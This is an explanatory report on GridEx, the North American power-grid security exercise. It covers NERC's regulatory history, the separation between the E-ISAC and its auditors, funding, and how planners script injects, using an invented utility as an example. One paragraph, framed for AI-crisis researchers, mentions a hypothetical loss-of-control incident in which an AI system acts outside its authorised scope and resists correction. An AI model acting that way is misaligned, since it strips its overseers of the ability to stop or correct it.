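# GridEx, the North American grid security exercise, and whether AI developers could hold one like it

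## What GridEx is and the terms needed to follow it

GridEx is a security exercise for the North American electricity industry. Every two years since 2011, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) has invented a large attack on the power grid and had utilities and government agencies practice responding to it. Electricity companies use the E-ISAC to share information about threats. It is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that writes and enforces grid reliability standards under government oversight.

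The most recent exercise, GridEx VIII, lasted three days in November 2025. On Tuesday 18 and Wednesday 19 November, staff at more than 370 organisations responded to a simulated attack by a hostile state, most of them from their usual workplaces. This part of the exercise is called distributed play because each organisation runs its own version of a shared scenario at its own sites. Players received simulated news piece by piece and responded with the calls, messages and internal procedures they would use in a real attack. According to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* (2025), a security training company's registration page for players, a control team near Washington, D.C. managed and monitored the two days and gathered lessons.

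The executive tabletop took place on Thursday 20 November. The American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025) described it as a one-day, invitation-only discussion in which utility executives and senior officials talk through the strategic and policy questions of a grid crisis. Participants do not operate anything during the discussion. The tabletop has not always had a separate third day. In 2019, the executives held it on the second day of play, while the players were still at work.

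### How the grid is operated

Power stations generate electricity, high-voltage lines carry it over long distances, and local networks, called distribution, deliver it at lower voltage to homes and businesses. The large generators, the high-voltage lines and the control centres that direct them make up the bulk power system.

No single company owns or runs all of this. The United States alone has roughly 3,000 utilities. Some belong to investors, some to cities, and some are rural cooperatives owned by their customers. A large utility has a control centre where operators monitor the voltage and loading of their lines around the clock and open or close switches that can be hundreds of kilometres away. They can see their own network in detail, but neighbouring networks much less clearly.

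Reliability Coordinators exist because of that gap. Each is the organisation with authority over real-time grid reliability across a wide area, usually covering many utilities. It can instruct a utility to change a power station's output or, as a last resort, to disconnect customers to keep the rest of the system running. PJM, which covers all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., is one of the largest.

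The companies depend on each other this closely because of the physics of the grid. The grid stores very little energy, so operators have to match generation to consumption from second to second. Power also flows along every available path, regardless of which company owns it, in proportions set by the lines' electrical properties. When one line fails, its load shifts at once to the others, including those owned by other companies. If one of those was already near its limit, automatic protection disconnects it to prevent damage, and the load shifts again.

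The blackout of 14 August 2003 spread in this way. The alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working that afternoon, and the operators did not realise that they were losing high-voltage lines one after another as these sagged into overgrown trees. A monitoring tool at their Reliability Coordinator was also out of order for much of that time. Shortly after four o'clock the overloads began to spread from company to company, and within about ten minutes some 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario had lost power, most of them far from FirstEnergy's territory.

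No attacker caused the 2003 blackout. Operators normally run the grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one line or generator. This works well for storms and worn-out equipment, but an intelligent attacker can choose several targets at once and can also go after the data and telephones that operators need to recover. Ordinary training covers this only in part. According to PJM's *GridEx*, PJM regularly runs simulator drills with the companies that own the transmission lines, and it uses GridEx to test itself against extreme attacks meant to bring down electrical systems across the continent.

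### The vocabulary of the exercise

Distributed play inside a utility involves planners and players. Planners, who know the script, adapt the shared scenario to their own organisation beforehand and run it during the two days. Players respond to events without knowing what is coming, usually while working in their regular jobs.

Planners move the story along with injects, which are pieces of simulated news or data meant to make players respond, such as an email from a supplier, a false reading on a screen, or a call from a reporter. The master scenario events list is the schedule of all the injects in an exercise. Right after the exercise, the participants hold a hotwash, a short discussion to record what went well and what went badly.

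In one part of the GridEx VIII scenario, several drones targeted a switchyard, the outdoor equipment that connects a power station to the high-voltage lines, at a nuclear power station, Utility Dive reported. A utility planner might build on this in her events list. At 10:15, a guard would phone the security desk to report three drones over the fence. At 10:25, the control room would receive word that a transformer had tripped. At 10:40, a local television station would call the press office to ask about smoke.

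Each of these injects goes to a different desk, and much of what the planner wants to learn is how well the desks communicate, such as whether the security desk told the control room about the drones before the transformer tripped, and whether anyone called the Reliability Coordinator. The players may also run into a limit that skill can't overcome. Kimberly Mielcarek, a vice president at NERC, told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". Federal rules treat a drone in flight like any other aircraft, so a player who proposes to bring one down has found a legal problem that government would have to solve.

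### Talking through a response and carrying it out

Emergency planners distinguish discussion exercises from those in which staff carry out their real procedures. In a tabletop, the usual form of discussion exercise, participants hear a scenario and describe what they would do. In a functional exercise, staff respond in real time with their own tools. They open the emergency plan, call the number on the contact list and write the report for the regulator, but they don't operate the grid equipment, so no customer loses power.

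Tabletop discussions and functional exercises expose different mistakes. A discussion is good at exposing confusion about authority, such as two managers who each believe the other decides when to disconnect a plant from the internet. It is bad at exposing plans that read well but fail in use, because a manager can say "we would switch to the satellite phones" and the conversation moves on. In a functional exercise, a player has to find the phones and check that they are charged. In the 2019 exercise, planners simulated the loss or degradation of normal communications, and players had to identify alternatives and use their backup tools, as Kate Ledesma of the E-ISAC recounted in Security Magazine's *GridEx*. One stated objective of GridEx VIII was to find weaknesses in the four layers of communication (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency) that the industry relies on in a crisis.

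Ledesma calls GridEx the largest functional exercise devoted to a single sector. That fairly describes its core, but not all of its activities. Before the 2019 exercise, Sean Lyngaas reported in CyberScoop's *‘GridEx’ offers stiff security test for an industry that welcomes the challenge* that participants could choose scenarios to suit their skill level, with some defending against simulated attacks at a keyboard and others only discussing the threats.

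In 2025, the E-ISAC added two lighter formats for organisations that could not spare the staff for the full exercise. Graham (2025), head of security at Basin Electric, a power cooperative in North Dakota, described both in *GridEx VIII*. The first, GridEx-in-a-Box, comes with shortened events lists for two brief scenarios, one cyber and one physical, from which a small planning team picks the injects that fit its own systems. The second is a slide deck with facilitator notes, which a utility can use to walk its staff through roles and decisions without any real-time play. Both are sensible ways to bring in small utilities, but a utility that "took part in GridEx" may now have spent two days working through its real procedures or held a meeting around a set of slides, and these are not equal evidence that it is ready for an attack.

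No one passes or fails GridEx, and the E-ISAC describes the setting as no-fault. Matt Duncan, a NERC official, told CyberScoop that the exercise is "purposely designed to overwhelm even the most prepared organizations". The scenario is supposed to run past the point at which a utility's plans stop working, so if a utility copes comfortably for two days, its planners probably made it too easy.

### The exercises so far

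The basic form of the series has been stable since 2011, while the attacks have become more varied.

| Exercise | Date | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx I | November 2011 | A cyber incident affecting utilities |
| GridEx II | November 2013 | Cyber attacks together with physical attacks on the grid |
| GridEx III | November 2015 | Coordinated cyber and physical attacks on the grid |
| GridEx IV | November 2017 | Attacks on control systems, power stations and transmission, with long and widespread outages |
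| GridEx V | November 2019 | A state-sponsored attack with the threat of copycats, fuel shortages and compromised suppliers |
| GridEx VI | 16–17 November 2021 | A hostile state attacks the grid, partly through the supply chain for critical components |
| GridEx VII | 14–15 November 2023; tabletop 16 November | Coordinated cyber and physical attacks, which each organisation adapted to its own needs |
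| GridEx VIII | 18–19 November 2025; tabletop 20 November | A hostile state attacks the grid; the story includes drones, military threats and a sporting event |

The scenarios have tended to reflect recent events. Ledesma explains that NERC wrote the first one with Stuxnet in mind. This computer worm, aimed at Iran's nuclear facilities, had shown that malicious software could damage industrial machinery as well as steal data. In April 2013, a rifle attack on the Metcalf substation in California caused more than $15 million in damage and strengthened the case for rehearsing cyber and physical attacks together. Over the first decade, the planners' material came to include ransomware, malware in industrial control systems, gunfire at high-voltage substations and explosions at natural gas pipelines.

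GridEx has also come to involve companies other than electric utilities. Many power stations burn gas, and control centres need working telephone and data lines, so an attack on either industry can become an electricity emergency. GridEx VI aimed to identify such dependencies on gas and telecommunications, and the objectives for GridEx VIII added water companies. CyberScoop reports that six suppliers attended in 2017, but the utilities hardly dealt with them during the exercise, which dismayed the organisers. The planners responded by making the supply chain a major part of the 2019 scenario.

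Drones were the new element of GridEx VIII that drew the most attention. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) lists them in its headline summary alongside the sporting event and the military threats. The planners chose well in including them. When NERC released its report on the exercise on 2 March 2026, the United States was at war with Iran, which had used drones successfully against American forces, and the Department of Homeland Security had reportedly urged energy companies to strengthen their security.

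GridEx IX is due in 2027, probably in November, when every exercise so far has taken place. NERC included a set of improvements for it in the March report (APPA, 2026).

People who study AI crises have reason to be interested in GridEx. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now build and run systems that could do serious harm. If an emergency spread beyond one developer, that company could not manage it alone, just as FirstEnergy could not in 2003. The comparison is limited because no high-voltage lines connect different developers' data centres, so trouble would have to spread by some other route. These researchers are most concerned about a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators cannot promptly stop or correct it.

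## Who runs GridEx, under what authority, and why utilities take part

The E-ISAC invites utilities to take part in GridEx, and no law or rule requires them to accept. But the E-ISAC is part of NERC, and other departments of NERC can fine the same utilities for an unguarded network port or an untrimmed tree. It is odd for a regulator to also run a voluntary, no-fault exercise, and the industry reached this arrangement after about forty years and several blackouts.

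### From industry council to legal authority

On 9 November 1965, a badly set protective device in Ontario disconnected a line from the Niagara power stations, and the overloads that followed left about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States without power. Some in Washington wanted a federal agency to oversee grid reliability. The utilities preferred to oversee it themselves, and in 1968 they founded the National Electric Reliability Council, which later changed "National" to "North American" to recognize its Canadian members.

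The Council wrote operating guidelines that it had no power to enforce. It relied on neighbouring utilities' engineers to complain when a careless utility put their companies at risk. This worked tolerably while utilities were local monopolies with no reason to undercut each other. In the 1990s, Congress and FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, opened the wholesale power market to competition. A company could then undercut its neighbours by spending less on reliability. After two large outages in the western states in 1996, expert panels recommended mandatory standards, but Congress did not pass them.

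The 2003 blackout changed that. The joint US and Canadian investigation found that FirstEnergy and its Reliability Coordinator had violated several of NERC's policies, but NERC could not fine either of them. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

In August 2005, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section requires FERC to certify a single "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards for the bulk power system. The organisation must be independent of the companies that own and use the grid, while giving them a fair say. The section does not name NERC, but NERC applied for the role and FERC certified it in July 2006. NERC changed from a Council to a Corporation in January 2007, and its first 83 mandatory standards took effect that June.

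Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, has said that the 2005 Act "has stood the test of time", according to the American Public Power Association. He is not a neutral judge, but neither Congress nor the industry has seriously tried to return to voluntary rules.

### How a standard is written, approved and enforced

A new standard usually starts with an event that exposed a gap, or with an order from FERC. NERC schedules the work in a three-year plan, which it updates every year. According to the *2027-2029 Reliability Standards Development Plan* (2026), NERC has to consider the priorities of the relevant government authorities when it prepares the plan. It then gives the draft to its Standards Committee and asks the industry for comments. Finally, its Board of Trustees approves the plan and files it with FERC.

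A drafting team writes the standard. Its members are largely industry volunteers, whom NERC describes as its own members and other experts on the bulk power system. NERC then posts the draft for comment and puts it to a ballot. Voters register in ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies, and their votes are weighted so that a segment with many voters can't outvote the others through numbers alone. A draft needs two thirds of the weighted vote. If it falls short, the team revises it and tries again. According to Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability body for most of Texas, one of the drafts open for an initial ballot in late summer 2026 would change the threshold at which utilities must report cyber incidents.

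The trustees adopt the winning text and send it to FERC, which approves it if it is just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC can also send the text back or order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself.

In 2026, for example, FERC approved a new version of CIP-003, one of NERC's mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for cyber and physical security. These standards classify a utility's computer systems as high, medium or low impact by how much harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid. T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid* explains that the new version requires utilities to detect intrusions into low-impact systems and protect remote users' passwords. The concern was that an attacker who broke into many low-impact systems at once could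 do as much damage as one who broke into a single major system. FERC approved eleven other updated CIP standards at the same time, and told NERC to ensure that utilities applied their alternative security measures consistently.

NERC delegates most monitoring and enforcement to six Regional Entities. One of them, ReliabilityFirst (2026), describes its job as auditing the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system under the authority of NERC and FERC. When an audit or a utility's own report reveals a violation, the Regional Entity usually negotiates a settlement. NERC then files the penalty with FERC, and the penalty takes effect after thirty days unless FERC decides to review it.

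The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have raised it above $1.5 million. Actual penalties are usually far smaller. In the best-known cyber case, an unnamed company agreed in 2019 to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards. The press identified the company as Duke Energy.

None of this binds Canadian utilities directly, because section 215 gives FERC no power in Canada, where the provinces regulate most electricity. NERC has agreements with the provincial authorities, and each province adopts the standards in its own way. Ontario makes them binding through its electricity market rules, Quebec's energy regulator approves them, and Alberta adapts them into its own versions. NERC sometimes writes a variation for Canada, such as the Canadian revisions to the extreme cold standard that Texas RE listed as open for ballot. Congress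 put a non-profit between FERC and the utilities partly because the provinces could work with a joint North American body much more easily than they could accept rules written by an American agency.

### Whether the industry regulates itself

Critics of NERC say it is still the old industry council, now with government authority. Utility employees draft its rules, utilities hold much of the vote on them, and a committee of NERC's members elects the trustees. A company that would have to pay to comply with a strict rule can therefore argue for a weaker one at every stage before the draft reaches FERC.

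The history of cyber incident reporting supports the critics. CIP-008, the incident response standard, used to require a report only if an attack had compromised or disrupted a reliability function. Under that rule, utilities reported no incidents in 2015 or 2016. FERC did not believe this reflected the real threat, and in 2018 it ordered NERC to make utilities report attempted break-ins as well. NERC complied, but its new version let each utility define what counted as an attempt. NERC opened another project on the reporting threshold in 2022. That project produced the draft that was up for an initial ballot in 2026.

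NERC's defenders reply that FERC can order and reject standards, and has done both. In March 2014, less than a year after the rifle attack on the Metcalf substation, FERC gave NERC ninety days to propose a standard for the physical security of critical substations. NERC met the deadline. In 2012, FERC sent back a planning standard because its conditions for deliberately disconnecting customers were too vague to enforce. NERC's trustees can also step in when the industry votes down a standard that FERC has ordered. In August 2024, they did so over a standard for how solar, wind and battery plants behave during grid disturbances, ordering a technical conference and a new ballot. The revised draft passed that October.

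NERC is therefore not legally self-regulating, because FERC decides which problems it must address and whether the result is good enough. But the industry decides most of the detail, and the detail can undo much of what FERC wanted, as the reporting threshold shows. Outsiders also have trouble judging how strictly NERC enforces the CIP standards, since FERC and NERC stopped publishing CIP penalty cases in 2020 for fear of helping attackers.

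GridEx is not a standard, so this system of orders and ballots doesn't apply to it. NERC's trustees can hold it without a two-thirds vote of the industry, and a utility that doesn't take part violates no requirement that NERC's auditors would check.

### The wall between the E-ISAC and the auditors

In 1998, President Clinton asked each critical industry to set up a centre for sharing information about threats. The electricity industry's centre, the E-ISAC, opened the next year at NERC, which had no power to fine anyone until 2007. After that, a utility that reported a break-in to the E-ISAC was telling part of its own regulator, and the break-in might well have succeeded because the utility had violated a standard.

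NERC's answer was to separate the two functions by rule. NERC's *E-ISAC Code of Conduct* sets out a policy of the Board of Trustees that dates from 2012 or 2013, depending on the version of the code. It restricts both sides:

- E-ISAC staff may not report possible violations that they learn about in their work to NERC's compliance and enforcement staff, either directly or indirectly.
- Compliance and enforcement staff may not obtain, or try to obtain, information about possible violations from E-ISAC staff.

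The second rule matters as much as the first because it forbids auditors from even asking. The code also limits what E-ISAC staff may do with protected information outside the centre.

The E-ISAC is part of NERC, though NERC calls it "organizationally isolated" from its enforcement processes. The E-ISAC's chief executive, Michael Ball, and NERC's senior vice president for regulatory oversight work for the same corporation under the same president and trustees. The minutes of an April 2026 trustees' meeting list both men among the NERC staff present (NERC, 2026). The minutes also list Matt Duncan, now the E-ISAC's vice president for security operations and intelligence, who told reporters in 2019 that GridEx was designed to overwhelm its participants.

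Utilities have doubted for years that the separation would hold. They worried that if a security manager admitted a weakness in confidence, an auditor might ask about it six months later. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC), the group of utility chief executives that deals with the US government in a crisis, reviewed the centre in 2014 and 2015. Afterwards, utility executives got their own committee to guide the centre's work.

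A newer doubt concerns information shared with the people who write standards. RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reported that NERC had sought to reassure FERC that the E-ISAC does not breach utilities' confidentiality when it shares information for developing standards. Some information does reach them, as a Texas RE presentation (2026) on the future of the CIP standards lists the E-ISAC among the sources that planners use to identify risks.

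The policy allows this, since it only keeps information about possible violations away from enforcement staff. A utility should not be fined for telling the E-ISAC about a common weakness, but in a few years it may have to pay to comply with a new rule. This seems fair as long as nobody can trace the weakness to a particular company, because a sharing centre would waste much of what it learned if that knowledge never influenced the rules.

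The code binds NERC's own staff. During GridEx, a player may also reveal a problem to a neighbouring utility, a state official or a federal agency, and the code does not govern what they do with that information.

### Who pays

NERC gets most of its money from assessments, which are charges on the organisations that supply electricity to customers. Each pays in proportion to the electricity its area consumes and passes the cost on in its customers' bills. The six Regional Entities raise money in the same way. The regional boards, the NERC board and then FERC approve each budget, according to ReliabilityFirst. RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver* reports that FERC approved the 2026 budgets and a waiver of NERC's rules on the use of penalty funds. Those rules normally put penalty money towards the following year's budget, so that fines reduce assessments instead of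 giving the enforcers extra money.

The assessments are rising quickly. APPA, LPPC and TAPS, three associations that represent public power utilities and others that depend on the transmission grid, calculated in their *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026) that NERC's assessments would reach $153 million in 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. NERC's draft plan would raise them by 10.3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, partly to refill its reserves. These figures imply assessments of about $114 million in 2026.

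These sums are small for any single customer. The United States and Canada together use well over four billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so even $153 million comes to three or four cents per megawatt-hour. A household that uses ten megawatt-hours a year would pay less than fifty cents for NERC, plus an additional amount for its Regional Entity.

The associations do not oppose the spending itself, but they want growth slightly below ten percent, less duplication of federal agencies' cybersecurity work, and a statement of what each major investment should achieve and how NERC will measure it. They do not mention GridEx, although GridEx IX falls in the first year of the plan. Their demand for measurable results would be hard to meet for GridEx, because a good exercise produces failures that a bad one may not.

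The E-ISAC's budget is part of NERC's. Utilities pay no entry fee for GridEx, but they do pay for their own staff. A utility that assigns forty people to both days of distributed play gives up eighty working days, plus the months its planners spend preparing.

### Why utilities join an exercise they may skip

Utilities have not always followed NERC's voluntary recommendations. In 2013, two members of Congress, Edward Markey and Henry Waxman, published a survey that asked utilities about their defences against Stuxnet, the worm that inspired the first GridEx. About nine in ten of the investor-owned utilities that answered said they had taken the mandatory measures, but only about a fifth said they had taken the voluntary ones. GridEx is also voluntary and takes more effort than most recommendations, so its popularity needs explaining.

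Utilities take part partly because an exercise can satisfy a legal duty. Graham, who is responsible for both compliance and security at his cooperative, points out that GridEx can help utilities meet the testing requirements in CIP-008 and CIP-003. CIP-008, which covers high- and medium-impact systems, requires a utility to test its cyber incident response plan at least once every 15 calendar months. Responding to a real reportable incident, holding a paper drill or tabletop, or running an operational exercise all count as tests. CIP-003 offers the same choices for low-impact systems but requires a test only every 36 calendar months.

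The test has to involve a reportable cyber incident, so a utility that plays only the drone and gunfire parts of GridEx does not meet the requirement. GridEx takes place every 24 months, which is often enough for CIP-003 but not for CIP-008. A utility that used GridEx VII in November 2023 as its CIP-008 test had to hold another test by the end of February 2025, nine months before GridEx VIII. Graham suggests using GridEx-in-a-Box and the prepared tabletop in the years between exercises.

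More importantly, a tabletop exercise earns the same credit as two days of full play. A company that cared only about the requirement could have its response team talk through an incident for an afternoon and file the notes. Many small distribution utilities have no equipment that the CIP standards cover, so they get no credit for either format. The credit saves work for a company that already wants to take part, but it can't be the main reason the most heavily involved companies do so.

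Claiming the credit also creates some tension with the promise of a no-fault exercise. After a CIP-008 test, the utility has 90 days to write down any lessons and update its plan. An auditor can ask for dated proof of the test, such as a lessons-learned report or the notes and logs from the day. The E-ISAC will not pass on what went wrong, but a utility that claims the credit may have to show an auditor some of the same material, so a cautious lawyer might prefer to keep the report short.

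The presence of other companies is a better reason to take part. A utility can test its own plans whenever it likes, but it cannot on its own get its neighbours, its Reliability Coordinator and the FBI to respond to the same simulated emergency at the same time. Each company that joins makes the exercise more realistic for the others, including when they practise mutual aid. Ledesma wrote in Security Magazine that players in the 2019 exercise activated the Cyber Mutual Assistance Program, through which utilities lend each other cybersecurity staff and resources in an emergency. She adds that participants consistently report that GridEx helped them assess and improve their response. The E-ISAC employed her when she wrote this, and satisfied participants are the most likely to report back, but this is still a believable reason to take part.

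Chief executives may also put pressure on each other. Some attend the executive tabletop with their peers and senior officials, and it would be awkward to discuss a national emergency there if their own company weren't taking part in the exercise. This is an inference from the guest list, and it applies only to companies large enough to be invited. Free materials matter more to small utilities. A rural cooperative with two security staff may not have the skills to invent a believable attack and write the injects for it, and the E-ISAC has already done most of that work.

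### Legal protection for companies that share information

Companies also need to know that what they say will not be used against them in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat indicators with each other and with federal agencies (Geller, 2026, *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). An indicator might be an internet address that attackers use or the signature of a piece of malware. The Act also stops regulators from using the shared indicators to punish a company's lawful activities, though they may use them to inform new cybersecurity rules. The E-ISAC offers companies much the same terms.

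The Act was written for real threats, and much of what a utility reveals during GridEx falls outside it. For example, a utility's admission that its staff could not find the satellite phones is probably not a cyber threat indicator. Sensitive details about the grid that reach the federal government may be protected by another 2015 law, which allows FERC and the Department of Energy to designate them as critical electric infrastructure information and withhold them from freedom-of-information requests. For everything else, the utility depends on the E-ISAC's code and the discretion of the other players.

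Antitrust law is also a concern, because many of the companies in GridEx compete to sell power. A trader who learns that a rival's plant will be out of service for a week can profit from it, and competitors who discuss their outages may appear to be fixing the market. NERC's antitrust guidelines forbid participants in its activities from discussing matters such as prices and marketing strategies. The 2015 Act also exempts competitors in any industry, including AI developers, from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information for security purposes.

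These protections have become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing the Act for short periods. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November, six days before GridEx VIII began. According to Geller, it was due to expire again in December 2026, and by early November electric utilities had joined other industries in asking Congress to renew it.

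## Planning the scenario and running the two days of play

A utility that joins GridEx commits its planners to about a year of preparation for two days of play. ASIS International's *North American Companies Dive into Continent’s Largest Grid Security Exercise* calls those two days the culmination of a year's work. NERC scheduled planner registration for GridEx VIII, held in November 2025, to open in the fall of 2024. Registration for GridEx IX was open by 19 October 2026, when the security company Gate 15 (2026) published an interview with Jesse Sythe, who manages the GridEx programme at the E-ISAC.

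### The planning year

Planners register long before players because they build the exercise that their colleagues will play. Each organisation has a lead planner, who deals with the E-ISAC and recruits other planners from the departments that will take part. A large utility might have a planner for each control room and power station. In a small utility, the lead planner may have to do all the planning.

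The E-ISAC then holds three planning meetings, in the sequence that US government agencies use for most emergency exercises. At the initial planning meeting, planners hear the objectives and the outline of the scenario. Afterwards, they decide what their own organisation will test and which sites and teams will play. At the midterm meeting, they work through the scenario in more detail, along with the draft of the master scenario events list. At the final meeting, they check the finished materials, the timetable and the contact lists. Planners try not to change anything important after that, because hundreds of people have by then built their own events around the shared ones. Moving a simulated attack from the morning to the afternoon, for example, would disrupt all their scripts.

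The E-ISAC also runs webinars on how to prepare and run the exercise. Planners need this training because most of them plan the exercise only once every two years, alongside another job, and the previous planner may have left the company.

The E-ISAC writes the scenario with help from several outside groups, including the SANS Institute, planners from the utilities, and the national laboratories, which do research for the Department of Energy. The laboratories and SANS know how attackers get into industrial systems. The utility planners know how control room operators would respond, so they can spot an attack that looks alarming on paper but that an operator would undo within minutes.

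Manny Cancel, who led the E-ISAC at the time of GridEx VII, told ASIS International (2024) that he wanted utilities to work out how they would communicate with the government, how their response would change if cyber and physical attacks happened together, and what they would restore first. The purpose of overwhelming the players, he said, was "not to set people's hair on fire". He considers the scenarios realistic even though they overwhelm players. Cancel has taken part in every GridEx, either as a facilitator or as a player from Con Edison, New York City's utility, where he was chief information officer.

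### Turning the shared script into a local one

An entry in a master scenario events list normally gives the time and text of an inject, the planner who delivers it, the player who receives it, and the response the planner expects. The planner can then compare the players' actions with the expected response. If a simulated transformer trips at 10:25, for example, the expected response might be for the control room to call its Reliability Coordinator within ten minutes. Planners often keep a few spare injects for players who miss a clue. If the control room has not called by 10:40, a planner acting as the Reliability Coordinator can phone and ask why the voltage has dropped.

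NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018) separates the baseline scenario from its customisation. The baseline holds the events that everyone shares, such as the news from abroad and the general types of attack. Each planner decides which attacks make sense for her company. A planner whose utility owns no power stations drops the attack on a power station. If the baseline has an attacker breaking in through a supplier of control equipment, she chooses a supplier that can connect to her company's systems.

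Sythe did this work for years before he joined the E-ISAC in 2022. According to Gate 15, he coordinated GridEx II through GridEx VI at the Connecticut control centre of Eversource, a New England utility. He managed the injects and the events list and developed scenarios for a full-fidelity simulator, a training system that closely reproduces the operators' real screens and controls. When a line fails in such a simulator, the load on the other lines rises as it would on the real grid, and the operators can try to correct it. Without a simulator, a planner has to tell the operators by card that the line has failed, then work out the consequences of their decisions.

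Planners at neighbouring utilities also have to agree on some events. A line between two companies connects their networks, so if one planner's script destroys it, the other company's operators should lose it at the same moment. Otherwise, one control room will be dealing with a shortage while its neighbour offers to send power over the destroyed line. SANS lists coordinating companies' responses across a Reliability Coordinator's whole area as one of the objectives for GridEx VIII, and companies can only do this if their scripts match.

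Finally, planners have to keep the simulated emergency separate from the real grid. Exercise messages normally begin with a phrase such as "this is an exercise", and sensible planners warn the local police in advance. Otherwise, a simulated report of gunfire could bring armed officers to a real substation, or an operator could obey a simulated order and disconnect real customers.

### GridEx VII at an invented utility

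More than 250 organisations took part in GridEx VII in November 2023. The E-ISAC divided the scenario into five stages, which it calls moves, running from warning signs in the week before the attack to recovery about a week after it. GridEx VI also had five moves, according to ASIS International. This structure lets players skip the long stretches in which little happens, so they can face both the first suspicious email and the shortage of spare parts within two days.

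The following table uses an invented utility, Cedar Fork Electric. Its injects and the exact timing of its three middle moves are also invented. The utility has 300,000 customers, forty substations, one gas-fired power station, a main control centre and a backup one. Its security manager is the lead planner, and four colleagues help her. The operators on shift must run the real grid, so she has off-duty operators play the control-room staff from the training room.

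| Simulated time | Inject | Team affected | Expected response | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week before | A supplier reports that someone has misused one of its support accounts | Cybersecurity | Find out whether the account reaches Cedar Fork's systems, suspend it and warn the control room | The company has no current list of outsiders who can connect |
| Week before | A guard finds a cut fence at a substation, with nothing stolen | Physical security | Inspect the site, call the police and inform the E-ISAC | Guards treat the cut as vandalism, and nobody connects it with the supplier's warning |
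| First morning | Operators' screens show normal readings, but a field crew reports a line out of service | Control room | Compare readings with the Reliability Coordinator and send staff to key substations | Operators trust the screens too long, or too few staff can read the equipment on site |
| First morning | Gunfire damages a large transformer | Control room, physical security | Reroute power, keep repair crews away until police clear the site, and report to the Department of Energy | Managers send a crew into danger, or nobody knows who files the report |
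| First afternoon | Office telephones and email stop working | All teams | Switch to backup communications | Only one team has the equipment or the right numbers |
| First afternoon | The Reliability Coordinator orders Cedar Fork to cut demand at once | Control room | Disconnect customers in the planned order, sparing hospitals and other critical sites | The list of critical sites is out of date |
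| Second morning | Malware disables the main control centre's computers | Control room, cybersecurity | Move operations to the backup centre | The backup centre depends on the same computers, or staff cannot get there in time |
| Second morning | A false post claims that power will be out for a month, and the governor's office calls | Press office, executives | Agree on one estimate and give it to everyone | Different departments give out different estimates |
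| A week later | Crews cannot find a spare for the damaged transformer | Engineering, senior managers | Ask other utilities for a spare and plan for months without one | The recovery plan assumes that equipment arrives within days |
| A week later | The FBI wants the infected computers left untouched, but operators need them back | Cybersecurity, legal, control room | Copy the evidence, then rebuild the computers from clean backups | Nobody has authority to settle the dispute, or no clean backup exists |

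Some of these failures are easy to measure. NERC's standards require a utility to have its backup arrangements fully working within two hours of losing its main control centre, so Cedar Fork's planner can time the move. A utility must also send the Department of Energy an initial report within an hour of a physical attack that seriously disrupts its operations. During the exercise, the player fills in the real form but sends it to a planner instead of the department. If nobody in the room knows a fact that the form requires, the company has found a gap in its preparation with very little effort.

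Other failures appear only when one team's decision affects another team. When the Reliability Coordinator orders the cut in demand, Cedar Fork's operators might disconnect a district that contains a compressor that keeps gas moving through a pipeline. If that pipeline supplies the company's own power station, the station generates less power and the shortage gets worse. This happened on a large scale in Texas in February 2021, when utilities cut off power to gas facilities that they did not know were critical. A control room drill alone would probably miss the problem, because the operators would have carried out the order correctly, so the planner needs someone at the power station to play too.

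The planner also has to decide what to do when the players block an attack that later parts of the exercise depend on. Suppose the cybersecurity team suspends the supplier's account within an hour of the first inject, but the malware planned for the second morning was supposed to come through that account. If the planner announces that the attackers got in anyway, the team will conclude that its work made no difference. If she cancels the malware, the control room loses its only chance to practise moving to the backup centre. She might compromise by letting the attackers in through an older route but having them reach fewer computers. This rewards the team and keeps most of the test, but the planner has then partly decided how well the company does.

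Some apparent failures come from the exercise itself. If a player can't reach the sheriff because the planner playing the sheriff has gone to lunch, the log will show a failed call to the police. The planners need to identify such cases at the hotwash, while people still remember what happened. Otherwise, the company may spend money fixing a contact list that was correct.

Two days of play also leave out much of what makes a real emergency hard. SANS gave the hours of GridEx VIII as 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. Eastern on both days, fourteen hours in all. Unless a utility extends the hours itself, nobody plays through the night or hands a crisis they only partly understand to the next shift. In the table, Cedar Fork's repair crews have worked for a simulated week by the last move, but the players have gone home to sleep between the two days.

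### One scenario and hundreds of different exercises

Local adaptation is the most important design choice in GridEx, because it lets hundreds of organisations play at once. If each of the 250 organisations in GridEx VII had used only forty injects, their planners would have had to write or check 10,000 between them. A central team could not do that, and would not know which compressor feeds which power station.

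The arrangement also keeps each company's weak points secret. The best injects target real ones, such as a substation that the company can't easily bypass, and a planner who writes these herself doesn't have to send them to anyone. If NERC wrote every script, it would need to hold a detailed guide to attacking each utility in North America. The E-ISAC's promise to keep information from auditors would do little to protect that guide from theft, and many companies would probably refuse to contribute to it.

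The drawback is that no two organisations play the same exercise. Suppose that two utilities both report that they restored communications within forty minutes, but one had lost only its email, while the other had lost its email, telephones and radios. The second did much better, but the reported times don't show it. A utility can't safely compare its own results from one exercise to the next either, because the scenario changes and the planner may change too.

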